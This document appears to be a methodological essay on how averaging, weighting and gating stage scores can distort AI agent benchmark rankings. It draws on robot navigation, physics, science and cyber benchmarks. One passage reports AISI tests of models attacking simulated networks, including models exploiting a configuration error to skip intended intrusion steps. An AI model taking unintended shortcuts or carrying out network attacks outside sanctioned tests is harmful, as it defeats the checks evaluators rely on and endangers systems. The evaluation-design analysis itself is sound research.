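- The *mean share of stages completed in order* counts the stages each run passed before its first failure, divides by K and averages over all runs. It equals (N_1 + … + N_K)/(K × N_0), the average of the stages' reaches.
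- *End-to-end success* is N_K/N_0.

The table applies them to the four-stage missions of I2O2I-Nav.

| Score | Fixed chain | MODULAR-Agent | Agent's score divided by chain's | Value if no run finishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage average | 36.4% | 49.7% | 1.36 | up to 75% |
| Geometric mean | 32.7% | 44.8% | 1.37 | 0 |
| Lowest rate | 20.0% | 21.2% | 1.06 | 0 |
| Mean share of stages completed | 14.22% | 26.15% | 1.84 | up to 75% |
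| End-to-end success | 1.15% | 4.02% | 3.50 | 0 |

All five scores put the agent ahead, but its lead could be 6% or 250%.

End-to-end success estimates the chance that another run of the same kind will finish. A run that fails one stage gets no credit for the others. A system's high rate at one stage can still compensate for a low rate at another. Doubling one rate exactly offsets halving the other, because twice as many runs pass the first stage but only half as large a share of them pass the second.

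### What the geometric mean adds

The geometric mean is the rate that would produce the observed end-to-end success rate if every stage had the same rate. For the agent, it is 44.8%, because four stages at that rate give an end-to-end success rate of 4.02%.

With a fixed number of stages, the geometric mean always ranks systems in the same order as end-to-end success. The conditional success rates of the K stages multiply to the end-to-end success rate, P, so their geometric mean is P^(1/K), which increases whenever P does. The score contains no information beyond P and K and only changes the scale. The agent's 3.5-fold lead, for example, becomes a 1.37-fold lead (the fourth root of 3.5).

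The result doesn't hold between tasks with different numbers of stages. On two-stage missions out of a building, the fixed chain finished 14.0% of its runs, which gives a geometric mean of 37.4%. The agent finished only 4% of its four-stage missions, but its geometric mean on them is higher, at 44.8%. Adding a stage that every run passes would also raise the chain's geometric mean on the four-stage missions from 32.7% to 40.9%.

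The geometric mean changes sharply near zero, so a single lucky run can raise a system's score substantially. The chain finished two of its 174 missions, which gave a geometric mean of 32.7%. It would have scored zero with none finished, 27.5% with one, and 36.2% with three. Systems that never finish a mission all score zero, however far they got. Some evaluators add a small constant to every rate to avoid zeros, but the constant is arbitrary, and a stage that no run reached still has no rate to add it to.

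The geometric mean of *standalone* success rates doesn't have to agree with end-to-end success. Write s_k for the standalone rate of stage k. If every conditional rate is above zero, then

s_1 × … × s_K = P × (s_1/C_1) × … × (s_K/C_K).

The ratios on the right can differ between systems, so the system with the larger product on the left can have the smaller P. Suppose, with invented numbers, that system E passes each stage of a two-stage task 80% of the time in standalone tests, while system F passes the first stage 90% of the time and the second 60%. E has the higher geometric mean, 80% to F's 73%. In full runs, E's first stage leaves behind problems that lower its second-stage rate to 50%, while F's rates don't change. E therefore finishes 40% of its runs and F finishes 54%.

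The ratios also vary in practice. For the fixed chain, their product is 1.53 on two-stage missions that leave a building and 0.86 on those that enter one, calculated from the rates that Shu and colleagues report. The standalone rates therefore predicted too many finished missions in one direction and too few in the other.

### The weakest stage and the average distance

The lowest stage rate estimates the end-to-end success a system would achieve if it perfected every other stage. Improving any stage except the weakest doesn't raise this score, so the agent's large gains at leaving and entering buildings have no effect. If no run finishes, the score is zero, because every run that reached a certain stage failed there.

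Choosing the lowest of several measured rates also makes a system look worse than it is. If four stages each have a true success rate of 50% and ten runs reach each one, the lowest measured rate will average about 34% by chance alone. In I2O2I-Nav, the object search had the lowest rates and the fewest runs.

The mean share of stages completed estimates how far through the task an average run gets. It gives credit for partial progress and is zero only if no run passes the first stage. But runs that get far can offset runs that fail early. On a four-stage task, four runs that each complete only one stage get the same score as one finished run and three that fail immediately.

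The mean share also favours early stages, because a run that passes one of them can earn credit at every later stage. If the agent's exit stage never failed and its other rates stayed the same, its mean share would rise from 26% to 58%. A perfect object search would raise it only to 30%. The perfect search would increase end-to-end success more, so the exit is the better stage to work on only if the team cares more about how far robots get than about how many missions they finish.

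### Gates and partial credit

An evaluator can decide separately how much each stage is worth and which stages the others depend on. The high-energy physics framework *HEPTABench* does this with *gates*, which a run must pass to earn credit from any later stage. In its formula, a run's score is

(1/W) × Σ w_m × c_m × g_m,

where c_m is the credit for stage m, between 0 and 1, w_m is the stage's weight, and W is the sum of the weights. The factor g_m is 1 if the run passed every gate before stage m and 0 if it failed any of them.

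In an invented example, an agent has to submit a readable file, an intermediate result and a final prediction. The intermediate result is too inaccurate to pass but earns partial credit.

| Stage | Weight | Credit | Passed | Contribution if only the file is a gate | Contribution if the intermediate result is also a gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable file | 1 | 1.0 | yes | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Intermediate result | 1 | 0.4 | no | 0.4 | 0.4 |
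| Final prediction | 2 | 0.9 | yes | 1.8 | 0 |
| *Score* | | | | 3.2/4 = 0.80 | 1.4/4 = 0.35 |

The extra gate removes credit for the final prediction but keeps partial credit for the intermediate result. Which score is fairer depends on whether the final prediction can be correct without the intermediate result.

The formula includes several familiar scores as special cases. With every stage a gate, all-or-nothing credit and equal weights, the mean score over runs is the mean share of stages completed in order. If all the weight is on the last stage instead, the mean score is the end-to-end success rate. Without gates, the formula is a weighted average of the credits, so high credit on one stage can make up for low credit on another. *HEPTABench* calls a run's score its "reach", which is different from the reach of a stage.

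One of its two test campaigns asks agents to predict how many decays of a hypothetical particle a detector would see. The only gate checks that the submitted files are valid. The predicted yields carry 40% of the weight, the two boundaries of the region that the detector could explore carry 30%, and four smaller items share the rest. Predicted yields that are typically wrong by a factor of two earn half credit. An agent that got no credit for the particle's decay rates and lifetime, which carry 10%, but was perfect on everything else would score 0.90, just enough to pass.

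To keep a good main result from offsetting a bad one, *HEPTABench* also checks the largest of three errors, one in the yields and one in each of the two boundaries. Of the 20 runs in which agents had only general coding tools, 3 scored at least 0.90 and 6 kept all three errors within a factor of 1.5. With specialised physics tools, all 20 runs met both standards. The largest-error check isn't just a stricter version of the score, because it ignores the smaller items and uses a different threshold.

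In the other campaign, on eight symbolic calculations, mean partial-credit scores were higher than completion rates. Claude Haiku 4.5 with general tools had a mean score of 0.27 but completed only 6 of 80 runs, or 7.5%. With specialised tools, its mean score was 0.91 and it completed 63 runs, or 79%. As with the stage average, the gap was larger for the system that rarely succeeded.

### Strict and loose credit for the same work

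Even without gates or weights, an evaluator has to choose how much work must be correct before any of it earns credit. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* compares four choices in its benchmark, KNOWS, where web agents research a subject and produce a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. Its 110 tasks average about 25 checks each, grouped into about six checkpoints. The evaluator tests the finished work against each check, so the checks don't form an ordered chain.

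The table shows results for Comet, the best system tested, and for a hypothetical task with two checkpoints. In the hypothetical task, the agent passes both checks in one checkpoint and four of the eight in the other.

| Score for a task | Invented task | Comet |
|---|---|---|
| Success only if every check passes | 0% | 2.7% |
| Share of checkpoints with every check passed | 50% | 35.4% |
| Share of checks passed in each checkpoint, averaged over checkpoints | 75% | 70.0% |
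| Share of all checks passed | 60% | 64.7% |

Comet fully completed three of the 110 tasks, but on average it passed nearly two thirds of a task's checks. The two looser scores differ because averaging over checkpoints gives a small checkpoint as much weight as a large one. The choice of score can change which of two systems ranks higher.

Comet produced one slide deck with text and images so badly arranged that the researchers called it unusable. The deck scored 54% and 59% on the two looser measures but only 14% on completed checkpoints. The stricter measure fits the researchers' judgement better, although this is only one example, and they picked it.

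Strict scores are more vulnerable to grading mistakes. A grader that wrongly failed 2% of correct checks at random would reject about 40% of perfect tasks with 25 checks. An expert agreed with the benchmark's automatic graders on 82 of 100 sampled checks, so errors of this size are possible. The graders accepted a complete human solution to every task, but their developers had used those same solutions to correct them. Grading errors could therefore account for part of Comet's 97% failure rate, though the poor quality of much of its work suggests that they don't account for most of it.

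Loose scores can count one mistake many times. Comet failed 124 checks on the structure of its work, and 84 of those failures came from one task, where it produced a deck without the requested slide structure.

A partial score also needs a baseline, because some stages may require no skill. In the Minecraft benchmark *MC-EvoBench*, an agent that did nothing passed 1.5% of planned stages on average and reached none of the item and tool milestones, which the benchmark counts separately. Optimus-3, run through its action controls, got the same scores as the agent that did nothing. STEVE-1, one of the strongest systems, passed 8.4% of planned stages and reached 25.5% of the milestones, so either percentage alone would give a very different impression of the agent.

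### Average steps and completed attacks

For some dangerous capabilities, evaluators need to measure both partial progress and completion. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI agents can break into simulated computer networks. One test, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps and finished 3 of 10 attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and never finished.

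Opus 4.6 thus passed half of the steps but never completed the attack. Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps, or 69%, combines three complete attacks with seven unfinished ones. The complete attacks account for 96 of roughly 220 steps, so the unfinished ones averaged about 18 steps, not far above Opus 4.6. An agent that always stopped at step 22 would have the same average without ever taking over the network.

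Two systems with similar averages can also finish different numbers of runs. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.5 also averaged around 22 steps and finished 2 of its 10 attempts. A month after the first report, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10 attempts and a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10. The 95% Wilson intervals for these results are 11% to 60% and 31% to 83%, so even this difference could be due to chance.

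The average number of steps completed was useful even before any model could finish the attack. Every model before Mythos Preview had a completion rate of zero, but some averaged more steps than others. Evaluators can use these averages to tell that a system is approaching a complete attack, but not how close it is, because the steps may differ greatly in difficulty. Progress can also be measured in larger units. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the same 32 steps into nine milestones and scores progress by those.

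A list of steps requires a known route to the goal. AISI built such a route into "The Last Ones", but not into a harder network called Zero Energy. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that the models looked for their own ways in, and that a configuration error let them skip breaking into the network's outer computers. Scoring the intended steps could have given a successful attack a lower score for taking this shortcut.

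### How much one part should make up for another

Economists and statisticians face the same choices when they build composite indicators, which rank countries on subjects such as development or environmental quality. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives the example of one country that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators and another that scores 6 on all of them. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but the first country's geometric mean is 2.1 and the second's is 6.

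The handbook describes the arithmetic mean as fully compensatory, because a high enough score on one indicator can make up for any shortfall on another. The geometric mean is only partly compensatory, and gives a country more reason to improve its weakest results. The handbook also warns that the weights in an arithmetic mean are exchange rates between indicators and don't measure importance. If one indicator has a weight of 40% and another 10%, gaining one point on the first makes up for losing four on the second.

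The arithmetic mean, geometric mean and lowest rate all belong to one family,

M_r = ((C_1^r + … + C_K^r)/K)^(1/r).

When r is 1, M_r is the arithmetic mean. It approaches the geometric mean as r approaches zero, and the lowest rate as r goes to negative infinity. The smaller r is, the less a high rate at one stage makup for a low rate at another. For the MODULAR-Agent, a one-point gain in object search offsets a one-point loss on the outdoor route in the arithmetic mean. In the geometric mean, it offsets a loss of about 3.8 points, because the outdoor rate is about 3.8 times the search rate. If the score is the lowest rate, a small gain in search raises it despite any loss outdoors, as long as search remains the weakest stage.

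In 2010, the United Nations Development Programme switched its Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and income, from the arithmetic mean to the geometric mean. Under the arithmetic mean, a gain in one of the three scores fully offset an equal drop in another. The switch was meant to make it harder for a country to make up for poor results in one area with good results in the others.

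In *Troubling Tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2010), the economist Martin Ravallion objected that the index's new formula, a geometric mean, placed very little value on longer lives in poor countries. An extra year of life expectancy raised Zimbabwe's index by as much as an extra 51 cents of annual income per person. In the richest countries, the equivalent amount was almost $9,000. A geometric mean responds to proportional changes in each score, and Zimbabwe's income of $176 per person was barely above the $163 that scored zero. An extra 51 cents therefore raised its income score by about 4%, the same proportion by which an extra year of life raised its health score. As a result, a little economic growth could raise a poor country's index even while its life expectancy fell.

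Ravallion, who didn't defend perfect substitution, argued that other formulas could limit compensation without these exchange rates, and that the index's trade-offs should be stated openly. The index ranks countries as though these exchanges left them equally developed, even if it was meant to measure development and not to put a price on a year of life.

Conditional success rates don't raise this problem in the same way, because the counts determine how to weigh one stage against another if the goal is to finish missions. A one-point gain in object search produces as many finished missions as a 3.8-point gain on the outdoor route. No similar count can determine how many dollars equal a year of life, or how much an accurate yield prediction should make up for a wrong particle lifetime. *HEPTABench* acknowledges that other weights are possible and keeps the credit for each stage so that other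 researchers can apply their own.

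## When weights or separate reporting change the conclusion

Changing the weights in a composite score can reverse the order of two systems, but only if each does better than the other somewhere. Suppose systems X and Y score x_i and y_i on part i, and each part has a weight w_i that is zero or more. The weights add up to 1. X's lead in the weighted average is

w_1(x_1 − y_1) + … + w_K(x_K − y_K).

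If X scores at least as high as Y on every part, X *dominates* Y, and no weights can put Y ahead. If Y leads on even one part, an evaluator can put Y first by giving that part all the weight, though a much smaller change in the weights is often enough.

If one system does at least as well as another on every part, its average can't be lower. The same is true of the geometric mean and the lowest part, because neither can fall when a part improves. This holds only if both systems' parts are weighted the same way. Pooled late-stage success rates don't meet this condition, because each system reaches the stage with its own mix of easy and hard tasks.

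### The weight at which two systems tie

Suppose X leads by a points on part one and Y leads by b points on part two. If part two has weight w, X's overall lead is (1 − w)a − wb, which is zero when

w = a/(a + b).

This is the *tipping weight*. X ranks higher when part two has less weight than this, and Y ranks higher when it has more.

*FDE-Bench* (Ding, Zhan et al., 2026) tested seven language models on 136 tasks in which an agent has to get an application running on a server. The agent writes a new configuration in 66 of the tasks and repairs a broken one in the other 70. Two of the models had opposite strengths on these two kinds of task.

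| Tasks completed | New configurations | Repairs | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 59.1% | 80.0% | 69.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 42.4% | 88.6% | 66.2% |

Terra leads by 16.7 points on new configurations, and Flash leads by 8.6 on repairs. Their overall scores are equal when repairs have a weight of 16.7/(16.7 + 8.6), or about 66%, and Flash leads above that. Repairs make up 51% of the benchmark, so Terra ranks higher. A team that spends three quarters of its time on repairs would expect Flash to complete about 77% of its tasks and Terra about 75%.

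The tipping weight is only as reliable as the two leads. Flash completed 62 repairs and Terra 56, with one attempt per task, so the difference could be due to chance. If Flash had no real advantage on repairs, no mix of the two kinds of task would favour it.

### Three possible winners

In this example, the weights can match how much of each kind of work a team does. Weights are harder to justify when the parts are different abilities, as in *DISCERN*, which tests AI agents on scientific work at three levels.

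- Level one gives agents real biological data, sometimes with a planted defect, and tests whether they notice the problem and handle it correctly. Some datasets are sound, and agents lose credit for rejecting them.
- Level two asks for an analysis in which an unsuitable method can produce a plausible but wrong result.
- Level three supplies a file of evidence and asks for a new hypothesis and an experiment to test it. The agent then answers three rounds of criticism.

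The 203 tasks cover eight tracks, such as gene activity and protein stability. The evidence at level three comes from the researchers' analyses, so an agent's mistakes at the first two levels don't carry over. No average of the scores is therefore an end-to-end success rate. At level three, 0.6% of evaluations earned full marks.

The official score is the geometric mean of the three level scores within each track, averaged over the eight tracks. The last column of the table is calculated from the published level scores.

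| Model | Level one | Level two | Level three | Official score | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 86.1 | 76.8 | 72.8 | 78.1 | 78.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.1 | 78.9 | 70.0 | 75.8 | 76.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.3 | 81.7 | 63.0 | 75.6 | 76.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 77.7 | 75.4 | 69.1 | 73.2 | 74.1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 83.5 | 65.5 | 71.1 | 70.5 | 73.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 73.0 | 70.4 | 63.1 | 67.8 | 68.8 |
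| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70.9 | 62.1 | 58.4 | 62.4 | 63.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.4 | 36.0 | 51.0 | 39.8 | 41.1 |

Sol beats Opus on the official score, a geometric mean, but loses on the plain average. Opus is much weaker at level three than at the other two levels, which lowers a geometric mean more than a plain average. A small change in weights would also reverse the order in the plain average. If levels one and two share the remaining weight equally, Sol moves ahead once level three carries more than about 36%, compared with 33% under equal weights.

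Astra's lead over Opus is more secure. It lasts until level two carries about 52% of the weight, again with the rest split equally. If all the remaining weight goes to level one, where Astra leads by less than a point, Opus overtakes it when level two's weight reaches 14%, compared with 67% if the remainder all goes to level three. With three or more parts, the tipping weight therefore depends on how the evaluator divides the rest.

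Most of the ranking doesn't depend on these choices. In 19 of the 28 pairs, one model scores higher at all three levels, so no weighted average of the level scores can reverse their order. Astra scores higher at every level than five of the seven other models. In some of the remaining nine pairs, only an extreme weighting would reverse the order. For example, GLM-5.2 beats Opus by 0.1 points at level three but trails it by more than 11 at each of the other levels, so level three would need over 99% of the weight to put GLM-5.2 ahead.

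The level scores are averages that hide large differences between tracks. Across the eight tracks, the standard deviation of level-three scores is 13.5 points for Opus and 9.7 for Sol. Both models were tested on the same tracks, so a track-by-track comparison could be more precise than these figures suggest. Even so, a difference of 0.2 points that changes sign with the averaging method is a poor reason to prefer either model.

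Differences between tracks also affect the official score. GLM-5.3 scored 3.5 out of 100 at level two in the track on gene-editing experiments. A hypothetical model that scored 3.5 at one level and 80 at the other two would have a plain average of 54.5 for the track but a geometric mean of 28.2. GLM-5.3's low score helps explain why its official score is almost three points below its plain average.

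### Rankings that other weights left alone

In *DMAIC-Bench*, Peng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much their ranking of 13 agents depended on the scoring formula. The agents worked on 97 simulated quality-control projects, in which a failed check can make the next analysis invalid. In one project, inspectors disagree about which circuit boards to reject. Until their judgements are reliable, the recorded reject rate is a poor measure of how many boards are defective, so the agent should stop before analysing it.

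The benchmark's score starts with the harmonic mean of four measures. A low value pulls down a harmonic mean even more than a geometric mean. The measures are how many of the required analyses the agent ran, how many of the analyses it ran were required, how accurate its numbers were, and how often it made the right decision about what to do next. The score also includes penalties for misusing statistical methods and for reading withheld data.

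Peng and colleagues recalculated the ranking in 11 other ways, including with arithmetic and geometric means, the lowest of the four measures, and double weight on the decisions. GPT-6 Astra stayed first every time. Ten of the alternatives kept the same top three and moved no agent by more than two places. Scoring only the decisions changed the ranking most, moving some agents by three places and replacing one of the top three.

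This is good evidence that the leader doesn't depend on the type of average, but the set of alternatives makes the ranking look somewhat more robust than it is. Five of the 11 alternatives changed only the penalty for misusing methods. That penalty applied in 19% of runs and averaged about 2% of the score, so even quadrupling it didn't change the order.

Ding and colleagues changed their weights between versions of the benchmark. Their score gives credit for four layers: whether the system builds, starts and stays ready, behaves correctly, and meets the customer's other requirements. The original weights were 20%, 25%, 35% and 20%, and the revised weights are 25% each. The overall ranking of the seven models stayed the same, but some rankings within particular kinds of task changed.

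Changing the weights could affect the scores of only 261 of the 952 runs, or 27%. Of the other runs, 639 passed every layer and scored 100% under either version, and 52 failed to build and scored zero. The change couldn't affect the share of tasks completed, because a completed task has to pass all four layers.

On other benchmarks, rankings may change little under different weights because the same models do well on almost everything. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) found that a single underlying dimension explained 95% of the variation in scores across ten models and 23 cybersecurity tasks. In that case, changing the weights would rarely put a weak model above a strong one, though it could still reorder models with similar scores.

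However, choices made before weighting had large effects. When Berriche and colleagues used one consistent procedure to prompt the models and grade their answers, nine of the ten models moved at least three places on at least one benchmark. Models had ranked differently on some pairs of similar tasks, largely because one task gave partial credit or accepted alternative names and the other didn't. An evaluator who varies only the weights misses this uncertainty.

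### Weight and influence

A part's effect on the ranking of two systems depends on both its weight and the difference between their scores on it, since it contributes the product of the two to the overall gap. With equal weights, Astra's lead of 1.9 points over Opus in *DISCERN* consists of 0.3 points from level one, −1.6 from level two and 3.3 from level three. Level one has a third of the weight but little influence, because the two models score nearly the same there. A part on which all systems score the same wouldn't affect their order even if it had 90% of the weight.

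How much each part influences the average also depends on which systems are compared. Across all eight models, level-one scores span about 50 points and level-three scores about 22, so level one separates the models more. Without GPT-4.1, by far the weakest model, the ranges are nearly equal, at about 15 and 14 points. Evaluators sometimes divide each part's scores by their spread to even out the influence, but then adding or removing one weak system changes the effective weights for all the others.

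The number of checks can also act as a hidden weight. In an early version of their benchmark, Ding and colleagues gave partial credit for the share of checks passed in the last two layers. A single failed check led to five different scores across seven tasks, because some tasks had more checks than others. They now score each layer as pass or fail.

In Peng and colleagues' results, the ability the benchmark was designed to test barely separates the agents. When they should have stopped or changed course, the 13 agents made the right decision only 10% to 25% of the time. Their overall scores ranged much more widely, from 0.38 to 0.66. A reader who saw only the ranking would learn little about which agents know when to stop, and would not learn that all of them are bad at it.

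### Results that need separate numbers

Reporting accuracy separately for each kind of decision can reveal a weakness that the overall figure obscures. Peng and colleagues took 40 decision points and varied the data to create cases where the agent should continue and cases where it shouldn't. On average, agents were right in 92% of the first kind and 19% of the second. Their combined accuracy was about 73%. An agent that ignored the data and always continued would score 74%, because about three quarters of the cases call for continuing.

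Whether a change counts as an improvement can also depend on the weights. Peng and colleagues added an instruction that a justified stop counts as finishing the project and that invalid work earns no credit. The instruction made GPT-6 Astra much better at stopping, but also more likely to go wrong when it should have continued.

| GPT-6 Astra | Standard instruction | Permission to stop |
|---|---|---|
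| Right when it should stop or change course (52 decisions) | 23% | 79% |
| Right when it should continue (248 decisions) | 82% | 67% |
| All 300 decisions counted equally | 72% | 69% |
| Both kinds of decision weighted equally | 53% | 73% |

The instruction starts to look helpful overall when decisions to stop or change course get just over 20% of the weight. These make up 17% of all decisions, so the instruction looks slightly harmful if every decision counts equally, but very helpful if the two kinds of decision get equal weight. The right weight depends on how often checks fail in practice and how harmful an invalid analysis is compared with an unnecessary stop. Users can't get either figure from the benchmark, so they need the success rate for each kind of decision to apply their own weights.

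For six of the other agents, no weighting of the measured rates makes the instruction look harmful. Claude Fable 5.1, for instance, improved from 17% to 44% on the first kind of decision and stayed at 81% on the second. Some of the changes among these six agents are small enough to be chance.

Scores reported separately still depend on what the evaluator counts as a mistake, and changing the weights wouldn't reveal this. The benchmark penalises an agent for running an invalid analysis even if its report warns readers not to rely on the result. Experts reviewed a sample of reports from 11 agents and judged whether the agents had drawn invalid conclusions. On decisions where the agent shouldn't have continued, estimated accuracy was 17% by the benchmark's rule and 50% by the experts' standard.

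### How a profile can mislead

Publishing a full profile of scores avoids having to choose weights but gives readers more numbers to misread. *DISCERN* rates the novelty of the hypotheses that each model proposed. Astra leads with 67 out of 100, ahead of Sol with 42 and Opus with 41, but its score rests on one hypothesis from 20 eligible cases. Sol proposed 4 in 22 and Opus 17 in 21. Like a conditional success rate, the novelty score leaves out every case in which the model proposed no hypothesis.

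In a long profile, one model is also likely to lead somewhere by chance. Three levels and eight tracks give 24 comparisons between any two models. If the models were equally good throughout and the comparisons were independent, testing each at the usual 5% level would produce at least one false difference about 71% of the time. Someone who wants to recommend a particular model can usually find a row that supports it.

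A real lead in one track may not extend to others. *DISCERN* measures how consistently the tracks rank the models, where 1 means identical rankings and unrelated rankings average about 0.13. The values range from 0.29 to 0.57 for the six measures of analytical judgement and are at least 0.90 for the amount of text the models processed. The profile is therefore a much better guide to how much text a model will process on a new topic than to how well it will reason.

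An evaluator who names one main result before running the tests helps readers guard against mistaking a chance lead for a real one. The evaluator can then use the other rows to decide what to investigate next, and run a separate test to check whether a surprising lead is real.

### Choosing weights after seeing the results

An evaluator who sets weights after seeing the results can often choose the winner. In *DISCERN*, any of three models can have the highest weighted average, depending on the weights.

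| Weights on levels one, two and three | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | **78.6** | 76.3 | 76.7 |
| 20%, 60%, 20% | 77.9 | 77.4 | **78.7** |
| None, two thirds, one third | 75.5 | **75.9** | 75.5 |

Someone who preferred Opus could plausibly argue that analysis is the core of scientific work, and someone who preferred Sol could add that checking data is routine and shouldn't count. None of the other five models can win, because Astra scores higher than each of them at every level. The dominance rule therefore limits how much an evaluator can manipulate the ranking, but the order of the leading systems can still change.

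Evaluators sometimes have good reasons to change weights later, such as when they discover that a part doesn't measure what they intended. Ding and colleagues introduced equal weights after most of the runs were complete. They kept the original scores and reported that both versions gave the same overall order, so the change didn't determine the winner. If the order had changed, the original weights would have been the fairer basis for the main ranking.

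### A minimum report

Readers can check most of these problems for themselves if the evaluator publishes four things for each system:

- **Counts at every stage:** how many runs started and how many had passed each stage so far.
- **End-to-end success:** based on a separate test of the whole task if there is one.
- **Intervals:** the uncertainty in each rate, with an allowance for repeated runs of the same task.
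- **Weights fixed in advance:** the formula for any composite score, when the evaluator chose it, and how far the weights would have to change to reverse the main result.

The short table below pools Ding and colleagues' failure counts across their seven models. The last two layers can fail independently, so the benchmark records a run that fails both as a failure of correct behaviour.

| Layer | Runs that enter | Runs that pass | Conditional success rate |
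|---|---|---|---|
| Builds | 952 | 900 | 94.5% |
| Starts and stays ready | 900 | 790 | 87.8% |
| Behaves correctly | 790 | 693 | 87.7% |
| Meets other requirements | 693 | 639 | 92.2% |

The stage average is 90.6%, but only 67.1% of runs finished. Readers can calculate both figures from the counts, which they can't recover from the average alone.

Intervals can show that the difference between two models is too uncertain to justify arguing about weights. Gemini 3.6 Flash completed 75.0% of the tasks (95% interval 67% to 82%) and Claude Sonnet 5 completed 72.8% (65% to 80%). Ding and colleagues compared the two directly and found no clear difference. These intervals reflect variation between tasks, but not variation between repeated attempts at the same task.

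Even a complete set of counts is only as reliable as the tests that produced it. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) assessed ten popular agent benchmarks and found shortcomings in how all ten reported their results. Seven also had flawed methods for deciding whether an agent had succeeded. In one benchmark of airline customer service, an agent that returned empty responses passed 38% of the tasks, because some requests were impossible and doing nothing counted as the right answer.

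## Whether safety scorecards have the same fault

A safety scorecard rates an AI system or its developer on several safety criteria, often with one overall score. Averaging these ratings can also mislead, in ways that depend on how the criteria are related. Protecting personal data and charging customers correctly are separate abilities, so a system can be good at one and bad at the other. A content filter and a human reviewer are successive barriers against the same harm, so the harm occurs only if both fail. Other safety scores resemble conditional success rates, because they count only the runs that got far enough to do something dangerous.

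### Separate criteria

When criteria are separate, there is no end-to-end success rate for the average to misstate. An evaluator can check a system's refunds whether or not the system passes a privacy test. However, good results on minor criteria can still offset a complete failure on a critical one in the average.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) proves that no choice of weights can stop a system that fails a critical criterion from outscoring one that doesn't, as long as the other criteria count at all. The paper is about programs that read invoices and bank statements. Such a program can transcribe almost every character correctly and still turn a debit into a credit. To use invented numbers and equal weights, a system that scores 1 on four criteria and 0 on a critical fifth averages 0.80, so it beats a system that scores 0.75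 on all five.

The general proof has the same form. Let w be the weight of the critical criterion. A system that scores 0 on that criterion and 1 on all the others averages 1 − w, and a system that scores b on every criterion averages b. The system that fails the critical criterion therefore ranks higher whenever 0 < b < 1 − w. Raising w from 20% to 40% in the example would put the 0.75 system ahead, but the failing system would average 0.6 and still beat one that scored 0.55 on everything.

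With equal weights, a total failure also lowers the average less on a longer scorecard. The drop is 20 points out of 100 with five criteria and less than 3 with 37. A geometric mean would give the failing system zero, but if its critical score rose to just 0.3, its geometric mean would be 0.79, again ahead of 0.75.

Lonkar still sees a use for composite scores. A system should first have to pass a gate for each critical criterion, in the form of a maximum error rate, and a score can then rank the systems that pass. These gates need a lot of evidence. If n independent tests produce no errors, the 95% upper limit on the true error rate is

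1 − 0.05^(1/n).

An evaluator therefore needs about 2,995 error-free tests to support a maximum error rate of 0.1%. Splitting the 5% allowance for error equally among seven such gates would raise this to about 4,940 tests per gate. Invoices from one supplier often share a layout, so they aren't fully independent tests. The paper is theoretical and doesn't show how many real systems would pass.

### A 1% chance of the worst outcome

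Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, keep safety out of their overall score so that other results can't make up for it. The overall score averages three parts: how consistently an agent behaves from run to run, how well it copes with faults and rephrased instructions, and how well its stated confidence predicts success. Safety has its own score:

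safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations).

A language model judges whether the agent broke a rule, such as the rule to verify a customer's identity. It rates each violation as low, medium or high, which count as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.

An agent that does the maximum harm in 1% of tasks and none in the rest scores 0.99 on safety, the same as an agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of tasks. The safety score therefore still allows severe harm to be offset by its rarity. Keeping safety separate does prevent an agent from making up for harm with consistency. If safety had been a fourth equal part of the overall score, the 1% chance of maximum harm would have lowered that score by only 0.0025, which the agent could have offset by raising its consistency score by 0.01.

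The formula gives an expected loss, which is a reasonable summary of harms that add up, such as small refund errors, but a poor one of irreversible harms. The scale also has no level above "high", so exposing one customer's data could count as much as exposing everyone's.

A harm this rare may not appear in the tests at all. The customer-service benchmark used for the safety analysis has 26 tasks, and the standard procedure runs each one five times. Even if those 130 runs were independent, an agent with a 1% chance of causing serious harm on each run would cause none in about 27% of such tests. By Lonkar's formula, 130 runs without a violation rule out only violation rates above about 2.3%. Repeated runs of the same task tend to have the same outcome, so the evidence is weaker than these figures imply.

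Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models broke fewer rules than older ones, and that most violations were of low or medium severity. They recommend that organisations set minimum levels of safety and consistency before moving an agent from a trial into regular use. These minimums would work like Lonkar's gates, but a minimum of 0.99 on their safety score would let through the agent with the 1% chance of maximum harm. A separate limit on high-severity violations would address that risk.

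### A cap set by the worst criterion

Another approach lets the worst critical result limit the whole score. Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, use it in AgentPex, a tool that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and asks a language model to check the agent's runs against them. Each run's overall score is

the lower of (the weighted average of all criteria) and (the lowest score on a critical criterion).

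In Lonkar's example, this rule would give the failing system zero and the consistent system 0.75. In practice, the tool gave less decisive results when Sharma and colleagues applied it to 424 customer-service runs by three models.

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 57.6 | 62.6 | 62.9 |
| Rules on responses (critical) | 63.6 | 65.0 | 66.9 |
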